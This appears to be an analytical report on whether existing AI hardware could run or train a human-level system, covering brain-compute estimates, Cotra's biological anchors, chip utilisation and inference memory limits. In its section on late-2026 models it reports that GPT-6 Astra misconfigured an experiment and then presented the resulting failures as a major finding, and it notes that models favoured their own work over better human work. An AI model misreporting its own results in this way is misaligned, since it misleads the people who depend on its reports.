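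Energy use gives another reason to doubt the 10^21 figure. The brain could perform that many 8-bit operations only by working at the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy per bit, but Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that its cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times that minimum. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is near the practical limits, because a synapse does something that takes more energy than flipping a switch and because wiring uses energy too. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes his analysis. Either way, whether each operation needs a lot of energy or the brain wastes it, 20 watts can power far fewer than 10^21 operations per second.

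Cannell and Byrnes give similar estimates of the arithmetic needed but disagree about memory. A 2022 graphics chip could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes from its memory, a ratio of about a thousand to one. A brain has no such gap because it stores information in the same synapses that do the computing. A reader who replied to Byrnes accepted the figure of 10^14 operations a second but argued that each operation would require fetching about one byte. On that assumption, running the system would take a hundred gaming cards rather than one.

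Byrnes answers that the brain stores surprisingly little information. He estimated that the language model GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and held roughly a hundred times as much knowledge as a person does on subjects they share, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take up about 1 gigabyte. If it fills a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 can read a hundred times a second. Another reader objected that this estimate assumes a 2022 language model already contained everything that human-level language requires.

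Byrnes later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after considering Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes kept his 75 percent estimate, although the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory.

### How many brains the world's chips could match

Dividing total compute by an estimate of R gives the number of brain-equivalents. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 have a combined rated speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

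| FLOP/s for one system | Where the figure comes from | H100e per system | Systems on 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 0.1 | 200 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 1 | 20 million |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 100 | 200,000 |
| 10^18 | Simulated network of spiking neurons | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^21 | Dettmers's lower bound | 1 million | 20 |
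| 10^25 | Simulation including cell chemistry | 10 billion | 0.002 |

Using the 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 roughly doubles the values in the last column but changes none of the conclusions. The world's chips have enough raw speed for at least one human-level system unless R is above about 2 × 10^22.

For most values in the table, as with Bostrom's estimate, the world's total compute hardly matters for running one system. Bringing enough chips together becomes hard only near 10^21. The 60 or so largest data centres average about 200,000 H100e each, so a system at 10^21 would need about five of them working together.

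Total compute matters more for how widely human-level AI could spread. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 20 million systems running day and night would work as many hours as about 84 million people working 40 hours a week. That is only 2 or 3 percent of the world's workers.

### Memory and the software that exists

Brain-equivalents measure only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes as much memory and bandwidth as the arithmetic requires, so he warns that his estimates can't show which actual computers would be sufficient.

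A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's post estimated that simulating a brain could take far more chips for memory than for speed. He counted 68 trillion synapses, updated each one a thousand times a second, and found that 17 H100s had the rated speed to keep up. But at one byte per synapse, the strengths of the connections fill 68 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing them would take 850 H100s. At that rate, 20 million H100s could hold about 24,000 brains, even though they have the rated speed for more than a million. If Byrnes is right that 10 gigabytes is enough, memory would not be an obstacle, because a single H100 could hold the whole system.

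Dettmers now puts more weight on the physical limits of hardware, both in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* and in the debate *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where his arguments include the difficulty of moving data in and out of memory. His opponent in the debate, Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI, thinks better software could get much more out of existing chips, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025).

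The other gap is software, because an estimate based on the brain describes what is possible with the brain's algorithm, which nobody has. The hardware needs of today's AI models are easier to calculate because their algorithms are available.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or roughly 2 FLOP. Developers keep the sizes of the strongest models secret, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. A reasonable round assumption for a large model of 2026 is a trillion parameters, with 50 billion active.

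Such a model needs 10^11 FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, about fifteen times the speed of speech, that is 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's mechanistic range and only half a percent of an H100's rated 16-bit speed. But at 8 bits each, a trillion parameters fill a terabyte, so the model needs 13 H100s to hold its weights, and the conversation itself takes some additional memory. The model must also read 50 gigabytes of weights for every token, or 2.5 terabytes a second at this speed, about three quarters of what one H100 can read.

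Serving one user this way would leave nearly all of the arithmetic circuits idle. Operators therefore process many users' tokens together, so that each weight read from memory is used for many tokens. An H100 can do about 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and each token needs only two operations per byte, so the chip must process about 300 tokens at once to use its full arithmetic capacity. Models that use different parameters for different tokens need more tokens at once. The same 13 chips can therefore serve hundreds of people, but one person who wants a private copy still needs all 13.

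Current models do much skilled work but still fall short of doing nearly all of it, so a human-level system may need to be larger or use more computation per answer. Suppose it had ten times as many parameters and ran 100 streams of reasoning in parallel. It would then need 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the rated speed of five H100s. Its weights would take up 10 terabytes, the memory of 125 H100s. Twenty million H100s have enough memory for 160,000 such systems. Training one would take far more computation than running it.

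## Compute needed to train a human-level system

A computer that can run a finished model may be far too slow to train one. Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, can run on about 13 H100s, which have enough memory to hold it. Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 30 percent of their rated speed, the same 13 chips would take about 24 years to repeat that training.

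To turn an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s into a training requirement, we must also decide how long the brain's "training" lasted. It could be one childhood or the whole history of animals with nervous systems.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is the best-known estimate of the compute needed to train a human-level system. TAI is transformative AI, a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, which is close to the working definition of human-level AI, and assumed it would be trained with 2020 methods. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises her six estimates, or "anchors", each of which starts from a biological quantity.

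The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. Cotra counted 32 years, which is about 10^9 seconds. With Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, that gives:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra thought this was much too low, because the things engineers build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She also reasoned that if so little compute were enough, a training run like the one for AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II, would have had a good chance of producing transformative AI. She raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP but still gave this anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

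The evolution anchor is the total computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm, for a total of about 10^41 FLOP. Over roughly a billion years, that is 3,000 FLOP/s per worm, or ten for each of its 302 neurons. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which would raise the total to between 10^42 and 10^46. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10^45.

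Three of the other anchors start from today's neural networks. They assume that the model does about as much arithmetic as a brain in each "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. The requirement is then:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

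Cotra estimated the number of data points from experiments on how much data networks of different sizes need. The middle factor, which she called the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This takes no more than a second for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her report, so she used a short horizon of up to 17 minutes, a medium one of up to 12 days and a long one of up to 32 years.

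The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed and a long horizon, but it assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, fewer than a billion.

Whether a human lifetime or evolution is the better guide to training compute depends on how much of the brain's training happened before birth. In a discussion of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), one reader wrote that a newborn's brain resembles a network that evolution has already trained. Another replied that the genome, at under a billion bytes, is far too small to hold the knowledge in a brain with at least 10^14 synapses. On that view, evolution supplied a method of learning, and the brain gets nearly everything else from experience. This is a good argument that evolution didn't store much knowledge in the brain, but it doesn't show that finding the learning method took little compute.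 AI researchers still have to find one that is as good.

### One run on all the world's AI chips

Suppose a single developer controlled all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and could make them train one model together for 100 days, again at 30 percent of their rated speed. The run would do:

2 × 10^22 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP

The table shows how long the same chips would need for each of Cotra's anchors.

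| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Time on 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before adjustment | 10^24 | – | 3 minutes |
| Lifetime, Cotra's median | 10^28 | 5% | 19 days |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 530 years |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 5,300 years |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 160,000 years |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 53 million years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 530 billion years |

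Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

The hypothetical run is 50,000 times as large as the simple lifetime estimate but only five times as large as Cotra's adjusted median. It is 2,000 times too small for the short-horizon estimate and about two trillion times too small for the evolution estimate, a gap that no plausible amount of chip-making would close. Whether existing hardware is sufficient therefore depends on the anchor, and in 2020 Cotra put nearly all her weight on anchors for which it is insufficient.

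### Algorithmic progress

The medians in the table are estimates for training with 2020 methods. Researchers have since found ways to get the same performance with much less training compute, and this algorithmic progress lowers the requirement every year.

Cotra expected the compute needed to train transformative AI to halve every two to three years. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, a program from 2012, to reach the same accuracy, which means the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because image recognition is a narrow task that researchers could work on directly. She warned that she had done very little research on this part of her model.

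Progress turned out to be much faster than either rate. Astral Codex Ten uses Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 to estimate a threefold improvement each year, which halves the compute required every seven or eight months. Its explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the savings, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room for improvement.

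If the compute requirement falls by a factor of three a year, it falls about 730-fold over six years, compared with about fivefold at Cotra's rate. The faster rate lowers the short-horizon anchor from 10^32 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP. The 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 could perform 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, which is almost enough. At Cotra's rate, they would fall short by a factor of about 170. The medium-horizon anchor is out of reach at either rate.

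This calculation assumes that compute savings on tasks AI can already do carry over to tasks no AI can do yet. Nobody can measure that directly. Some savings may also appear only in very large models, so using a single yearly rate is a simplification.

The same mistake accounts for most of the error in Cotra's dates. She had estimated a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of her model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its median was 2043. Cotra and Davidson both expected "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model in 2025 and got 2030.

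The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two numbers, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for numbers like these instead of ranges.

### Other criticisms and Cotra's revision

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make calculations based on 2020 methods irrelevant. He argued that if those methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such change had happened by 2026, because existing methods kept improving as they were scaled up, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

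In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a review of the draft from April 2020, David Roodman criticised what he called its "ecumenical" approach. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors, so her result covers everything from the computation in one childhood to that in the history of life. Another method, from Bayesian statistics, averages two estimates of the same quantity in proportion to their precision, which gives a single, narrower estimate. But if the estimates are 10^28 and 10^41 and equally precise, this gives about 10^34.5, which neither anchor supports. Cotra's approach seems better when the anchors are rival theories, at most one of which is right.

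Another dispute concerns the size of the model. Cotra set it by comparison with the brain, then estimated how much data a model of that size would need. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found in the Chinchilla paper that developers should train large models on more data than earlier work had suggested, and Cotra raised her compute requirement in response. A reader objected that discovering a more efficient training method can't increase the compute needed to reach a goal, since developers can still use the old method. The reader is right if the goal is a certain level of performance. Cotra's conclusion follows only if the model must be as large as a brain and trained in the most efficient way.

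Despite this, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in the *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Her most important reason was that she now thought a model would only need to be able to automate most AI research, because it would quickly lead to better models. Such a model could learn mostly from code, which gives fast feedback, so she considered short horizons more likely than before.

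### What existing models took to train

The other way to estimate the requirement is to look at models that already exist. For the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, the standard formula is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations produce the prediction, as they do when the model is run. The other four calculate how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

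Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating each token takes two FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. Developers may discard many attempts without training on them, so the average per generated token is between two and eight FLOP per active parameter. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a developer used, which makes this stage harder to estimate.

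The largest reasonably supported estimate of training compute is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. xAI indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as pretraining. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so the largest runs had grown more than a thousandfold in five years. But the best model isn't always the one with the most training compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025.

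The 100-day run on 20 million H100e would use about 100 times as much compute as Grok 4's training. Those chips could repeat Grok 4's training in less than a day.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their 2026 models, so figures for them are projections. According to the Epoch AI numbers that Astral Codex Ten uses, the compute in the largest runs grows by a factor of about 3.6 each year. If that has continued since Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, equivalent to running 1.2 million H100e for 100 days. The true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower.

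### What the models of late 2026 can do

These models can do some work that very few people can. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

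In software, the best models often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They do best when the result is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that they can often handle massive projects of this kind.

They do worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested six models on its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade a person's. In the October round, the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but a manager would still have sent back every piece of work.

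OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes while running a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested newer models in November and that, again, none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and often settled for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

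The test is small, and 100 percent is a demanding standard, since people's drafts also get corrected. But the Remote Labor Index, a larger test of freelance work, supports the same conclusion. It measures how often a client would accept an AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model. The projects include architecture, video and 3D design, so the low rate partly reflects the model's trouble with images and specialist software.

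These models are therefore not yet human-level by the working definition. They can outperform nearly everyone at some of the hardest intellectual work, but they still fail at tasks that a competent employee does every week.

### From existing models to existing hardware

Companies trained these models in existing data centres, and each run used only a small part of the world's chips. The closer the models are to human level, the stronger the case that existing hardware is enough. If the largest run of late 2026 took 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the chips sold by September could do about 35 times as much in 100 days. That would be enough to train a human-level system if it needed no more than 35 times the compute of that run.

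The models are also improving quickly. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best AI completed 2.5 percent of projects, and Fable 5 completes six times as many. In Epoch AI's tests, Anthropic's best model scored 65 percent in October and 82 percent in November, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable.

But the remaining gaps could take much more compute to close than the earlier ones. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues that Cotra used for her estimates, ten times as much compute reduced a language model's prediction error by only about 11 percent. Small reductions in error have brought large gains in ability so far, but nobody knows whether that will hold for judgement and long projects. If such skills need feedback over weeks or months, the medium-horizon anchor may be the right estimate, and it requires several hundred times as much compute as the world's chips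 could supply in 100 days.

Closing the gaps might also require a new method. People learn a job by doing it, and they learn language from far less text than any large model does. One reader of Cotra's update estimated that a person takes in about 10^10 bits of language in a lifetime. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or up to 6 × 10^12 bits at a maximum of 20 bits per token. If AI lacks a more efficient way to learn, adding chips might not help much. But this is a weaker objection to the claim about hardware, since existing computers might be powerful enough to run the new method once someone finds it.

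Finding a training method that works would also take compute. AI companies run many experiments before a final training run, to compare methods and test them at small scale, and together these use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that less than half of this went to the final runs of the models it released. If a final run takes a tenth of the total, and the 5 × 10^28 FLOP had to cover the experiments as well, 5 × 10^27 FLOP would be left for the final run, ten times as much as for Grok 4.

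A developer that already knew the method could skip most of those experiments, so inventing human-level AI may take many times more compute than training it a second time. Experiments are also one source of algorithmic progress, so if the world stopped making chips, the compute requirement would probably keep falling, but more slowly than threefold a year.

### Two forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely about how much work remains before AI reaches human level. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

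The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Participants forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction.

Surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as hard as beating 90th-percentile professionals, so an easier definition doesn't explain the difference. Timing may explain part of it. The institute polled its panel in April and May, while the AI Futures Project published in November. By then METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the increase. From this, Lifland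 and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 percent.

The METR estimate is uncertain and covers only one company. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. The group's dates also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

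If the AI Futures Project is right, developers will train the first human-level systems mostly on chips that companies have already installed or ordered. If those systems arrive near 2050 instead, their timing would be weaker evidence about whether existing hardware is enough, because the delay could come from a missing method as easily as from a lack of compute.

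## Rated speed and achieved speed

Adding up rated speeds assumes that every arithmetic circuit in every chip works without a pause. Real programs never achieve this, so even someone who owned all the world's chips would get much less computation from them than the rated total.

Utilisation measures the shortfall. For a training run, it is the arithmetic the model needed, divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done in the same time at their rated speed:

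utilisation = (6 × active parameters × tokens) / (chips × rated speed × time)

The top line leaves out repeated work. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which keeps the chips busy but doesn't raise utilisation.

### What large training runs achieve

Meta used 30.8 million H100-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. At 10^15 FLOP/s, those hours could have supplied 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilisation was about 35 percent. Meta measured 38 to 43 percent while training ran smoothly, and interruptions probably explain much of the difference.

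The Chinese company DeepSeek also achieved about 35 percent with its V3 model of 2024, measured against the chips' rated 16-bit speed. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the rated speed is twice as high. Measured against the 8-bit speed, utilisation was only 17 percent.

More recently, in *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over the internet and compared the efficiency with that of H100s in a data centre. Each token requires about 5.2 × 10^10 FLOP, so chips at perfect utilisation would process 19 tokens per trillion FLOP. The data-centre chips processed about 6.7, or 34 percent of that maximum, assuming the comparison uses 16-bit speeds. The internet run was 63 percent as efficient as the data-centre chips.

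AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that the leading AI companies achieve 40 percent of rated speed. The 30 percent used above for a run on all the world's chips is only somewhat lower, and it may well be optimistic, because Llama's training used 16,384 chips, less than a thousandth of the 20 million in such a run.

Better software can raise achieved speed without changing the chip. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, reports that software improvements quadrupled the performance per watt of the GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Utilisation may have risen less, since engineers can also gain speed by switching to lower precision.

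### Where the rest of the speed goes

Some of the loss comes from quoting speeds at a precision too low for the task. Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell chip, can do about 15 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers but only about 5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. If a model trains badly with fewer than 8 bits, its developer can use only a third of the 4-bit speed. The totals given earlier use 16-bit speeds, so they mostly avoid this problem, but they understate how fast the chips can run tasks where 4 bits are enough.

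Chips also lose time fetching numbers from memory. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so the main multiplications rarely wait for memory. But other steps, such as rescaling results or updating the parameters, do only a few operations on each number, so most of the arithmetic circuits are idle during those steps.

Chips also spend time waiting for each other, because developers have to divide a large model among many of them. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, but links between servers carry only tens. Developers therefore keep the heaviest traffic inside a server and try to send data while the chips are calculating.

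One common way to divide a model is a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group has nothing to do until the first batch of data reaches it, and the first group has to wait at the end. In the simplest arrangement, with p groups and m batches, each chip is idle for this fraction of the time:

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 groups and 64 batches, the chips spend 19 percent of their time waiting. Using more batches reduces the waiting, but a model can usefully learn from only so much data in one step. When Meta doubled its chips from 8,192 to 16,384, it had to give each pipeline less data, and utilisation fell from 43 to 41 percent.

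In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so one slow or broken chip holds up the rest. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, about one every three hours. Most came from faults in the chips or their memory.

The individual chips were fairly reliable. Sixteen thousand chips running for 54 days add up to about 2,400 chip-years of operation, with one interruption every 5.8 chip-years. If failures are independent, the average time between interruptions is 5.8 years divided by the number of chips, which is half an hour for 100,000 chips, three minutes for a million and nine seconds for 20 million.

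After an interruption, the developer has to replace the faulty part, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since that save. Meta said that Llama's training made progress more than 90 percent of the time, so each interruption took up at most about 19 minutes on average. If interruptions took as long with a million chips, another chip would usually fail before training had restarted.

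Developers can save a run's progress more often, keep spare servers ready and automate restarts. xAI reported using a cluster of 200,000 chips for Grok 4, so larger clusters can be made to work. But a single run on all the world's chips could not stop for each failure, so it would have to continue without the broken chips.

Power limits also reduce achieved speed. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and it may slow down during heavy multiplication to stay within that limit. Meta found that Llama's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because of temperature changes. When thousands of chips paused together, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts, which strains the electricity grid.

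Finally, many machines are switched off or doing something else. This matters most for home computers and phones. If their owners let them work on AI for eight hours a night, at the same 35 percent utilisation as a good data centre, the consumer devices' 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s would provide an average of about 2 × 10^21. The AI chips in operation in September 2026, rated at about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, would provide about 10^22 if they ran all day at the same utilisation. Together, the devices and chips would provide about a quarter of their rated total, with roughly 85 percent of that coming from the AI chips.

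### Why running a model depends on memory

Utilisation can be much lower when a model is running than when it is training, because the chips have to read the weights again for each token of a reply. They also have to read stored results from the conversation so far, known as the KV cache. But they can process a prompt's tokens together, which keeps their arithmetic circuits busy.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6, a later version of Kimi K2, on a rack of 72 GB200s. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the rack can read them all in about 0.87 milliseconds. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, arithmetic becomes the main limit only when the rack serves about 870 people at once.

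For 25,000-token prompts, the crossover comes at only 130 users, because the arithmetic needed to compare each token with earlier ones grows quickly as conversations get longer.

Epoch AI then adjusted its model to fit 111 real tests of a closely related version, Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit, and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth when memory was. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time spent moving data between chips.

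After this adjustment, the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion tokens a second from 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million from 128,000-token prompts. Output differs by a factor of 40 although the chips' rated speed is the same.

Output also depends on how fast each user needs a reply. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the hardware produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 for each request. With five requests, each received 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to 804. A human-level system that had to think quickly might therefore need far more hardware than its arithmetic alone would require.

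### The Inference Performance Index

AI agents make these problems worse. An agent works through a task in many steps and may keep a very long record of files, commands and results. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations fill the chips' memory, so operators must move stored results to other chips or to cheaper kinds of memory.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index models how much work from a fixed set of agent workloads each type of chip can handle, and expresses the result as a number of GB300s. Multiplying a chip's score by the number sold gives its contribution to the world's capacity for running agents.

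Differences in chips' capacity for agent work can be much larger than differences in their FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent work but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. GB300s linked in groups of 72 also have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of nearly identical chips in groups of eight.

A rough calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows how memory can produce such a large gap. By Epoch AI's figures, storing a 128,000-token conversation takes about 4.5 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and loading the model leaves 140 gigabytes, enough for 31 agents, or about four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes, which leaves room for about 4,500 agents, or 62 per chip. Each GB300 can therefore hold about 16 times as many agents as each H100, before counting any difference in speed.

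A separate test supports the general result. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and measures how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 served 57.5 agents, while each H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory, served 1.4. The gap depends partly on the required speed, because a chip that can barely reach that speed will serve very few agents at once.

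Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The index also explains this difference. If a company with a million H100s buys 100,000 GB300s, its 8-bit compute rises by 25 percent, but its capacity for running agents rises by 250 percent. The gap between the two measures grows as newer chips make up more of the world's stock.

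For training, FLOP/s is still the better measure, because arithmetic is usually the main limit. For running agents, a total in H100e greatly understates the value of new chips compared with old ones. Hardware outside the chip also matters. Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested eight Blackwell chips on coding agents and found that adding shared storage for past results increased output 3.7-fold. Without it, 60 percent of the work of reading prompts repeated earlier calculations. WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to choose a test that showed a large benefit.

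### A phone, a gaming card and a data-centre chip

The table compares the iPhone 15 Pro, Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card and the H100 on the same measures, to show what different devices could contribute. The RTX 5090's speed and memory figures come from Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), and the H100's memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The phone's speed is for its neural processor at low precision, while the other two are 16-bit speeds.

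| Device | Rated operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 15 Pro | 3.5 × 10^13 | 8 GB | 0.05 TB/s | 700 |
| RTX 5090 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 120 |
| H100 | 10^15 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 300 |

By rated speed, about 29 phones equal one H100, but it takes 65 to match its memory bandwidth. The gaming card has a fifth of the H100's rated speed but more than half its bandwidth. Rated speed therefore overstates how well the phone generates text and understates how well the gaming card does.

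A phone can run a small model for its owner. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes. The phone can read it about 34 times a second, so it can generate at most 34 tokens a second, using less than 1 percent of the neural processor's rated speed. This is enough to summarise messages or answer simple questions. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* lists only small open models for its planned tests of portable devices.

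The gaming card can run a model with 32 billion parameters at up to about 110 tokens a second. It could also generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, as long as the whole model fits in its memory. But a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would need 32 cards just to hold its weights, compared with 13 H100s. Five gaming cards roughly match the arithmetic speed of one H100 but can draw 2,900 watts, about four times as much power.

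Training needs far more memory per parameter, because the chips must also store the corrections to each parameter and a record of past corrections. A common method takes 16 bytes per parameter, before counting intermediate results. At that rate, the phone could train at most half a billion parameters, the gaming card 2 billion and the H100 5 billion. Training a trillion parameters would take at least 500 gaming cards or 200 H100s, and the H100s have much faster links between them.

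## Who owns, rents and controls the world's AI chips

No developer can use all the world's AI chips, because most of them belong to other companies and are already in use. Accessible compute is the part of total compute that a developer owns, rents or gets from a parent company, before subtracting any loss from coordination. In the training formula, it is a × T.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies, which build data centres and sell computing time. Google DeepMind uses chips owned by its parent company, and has to share them with Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses.

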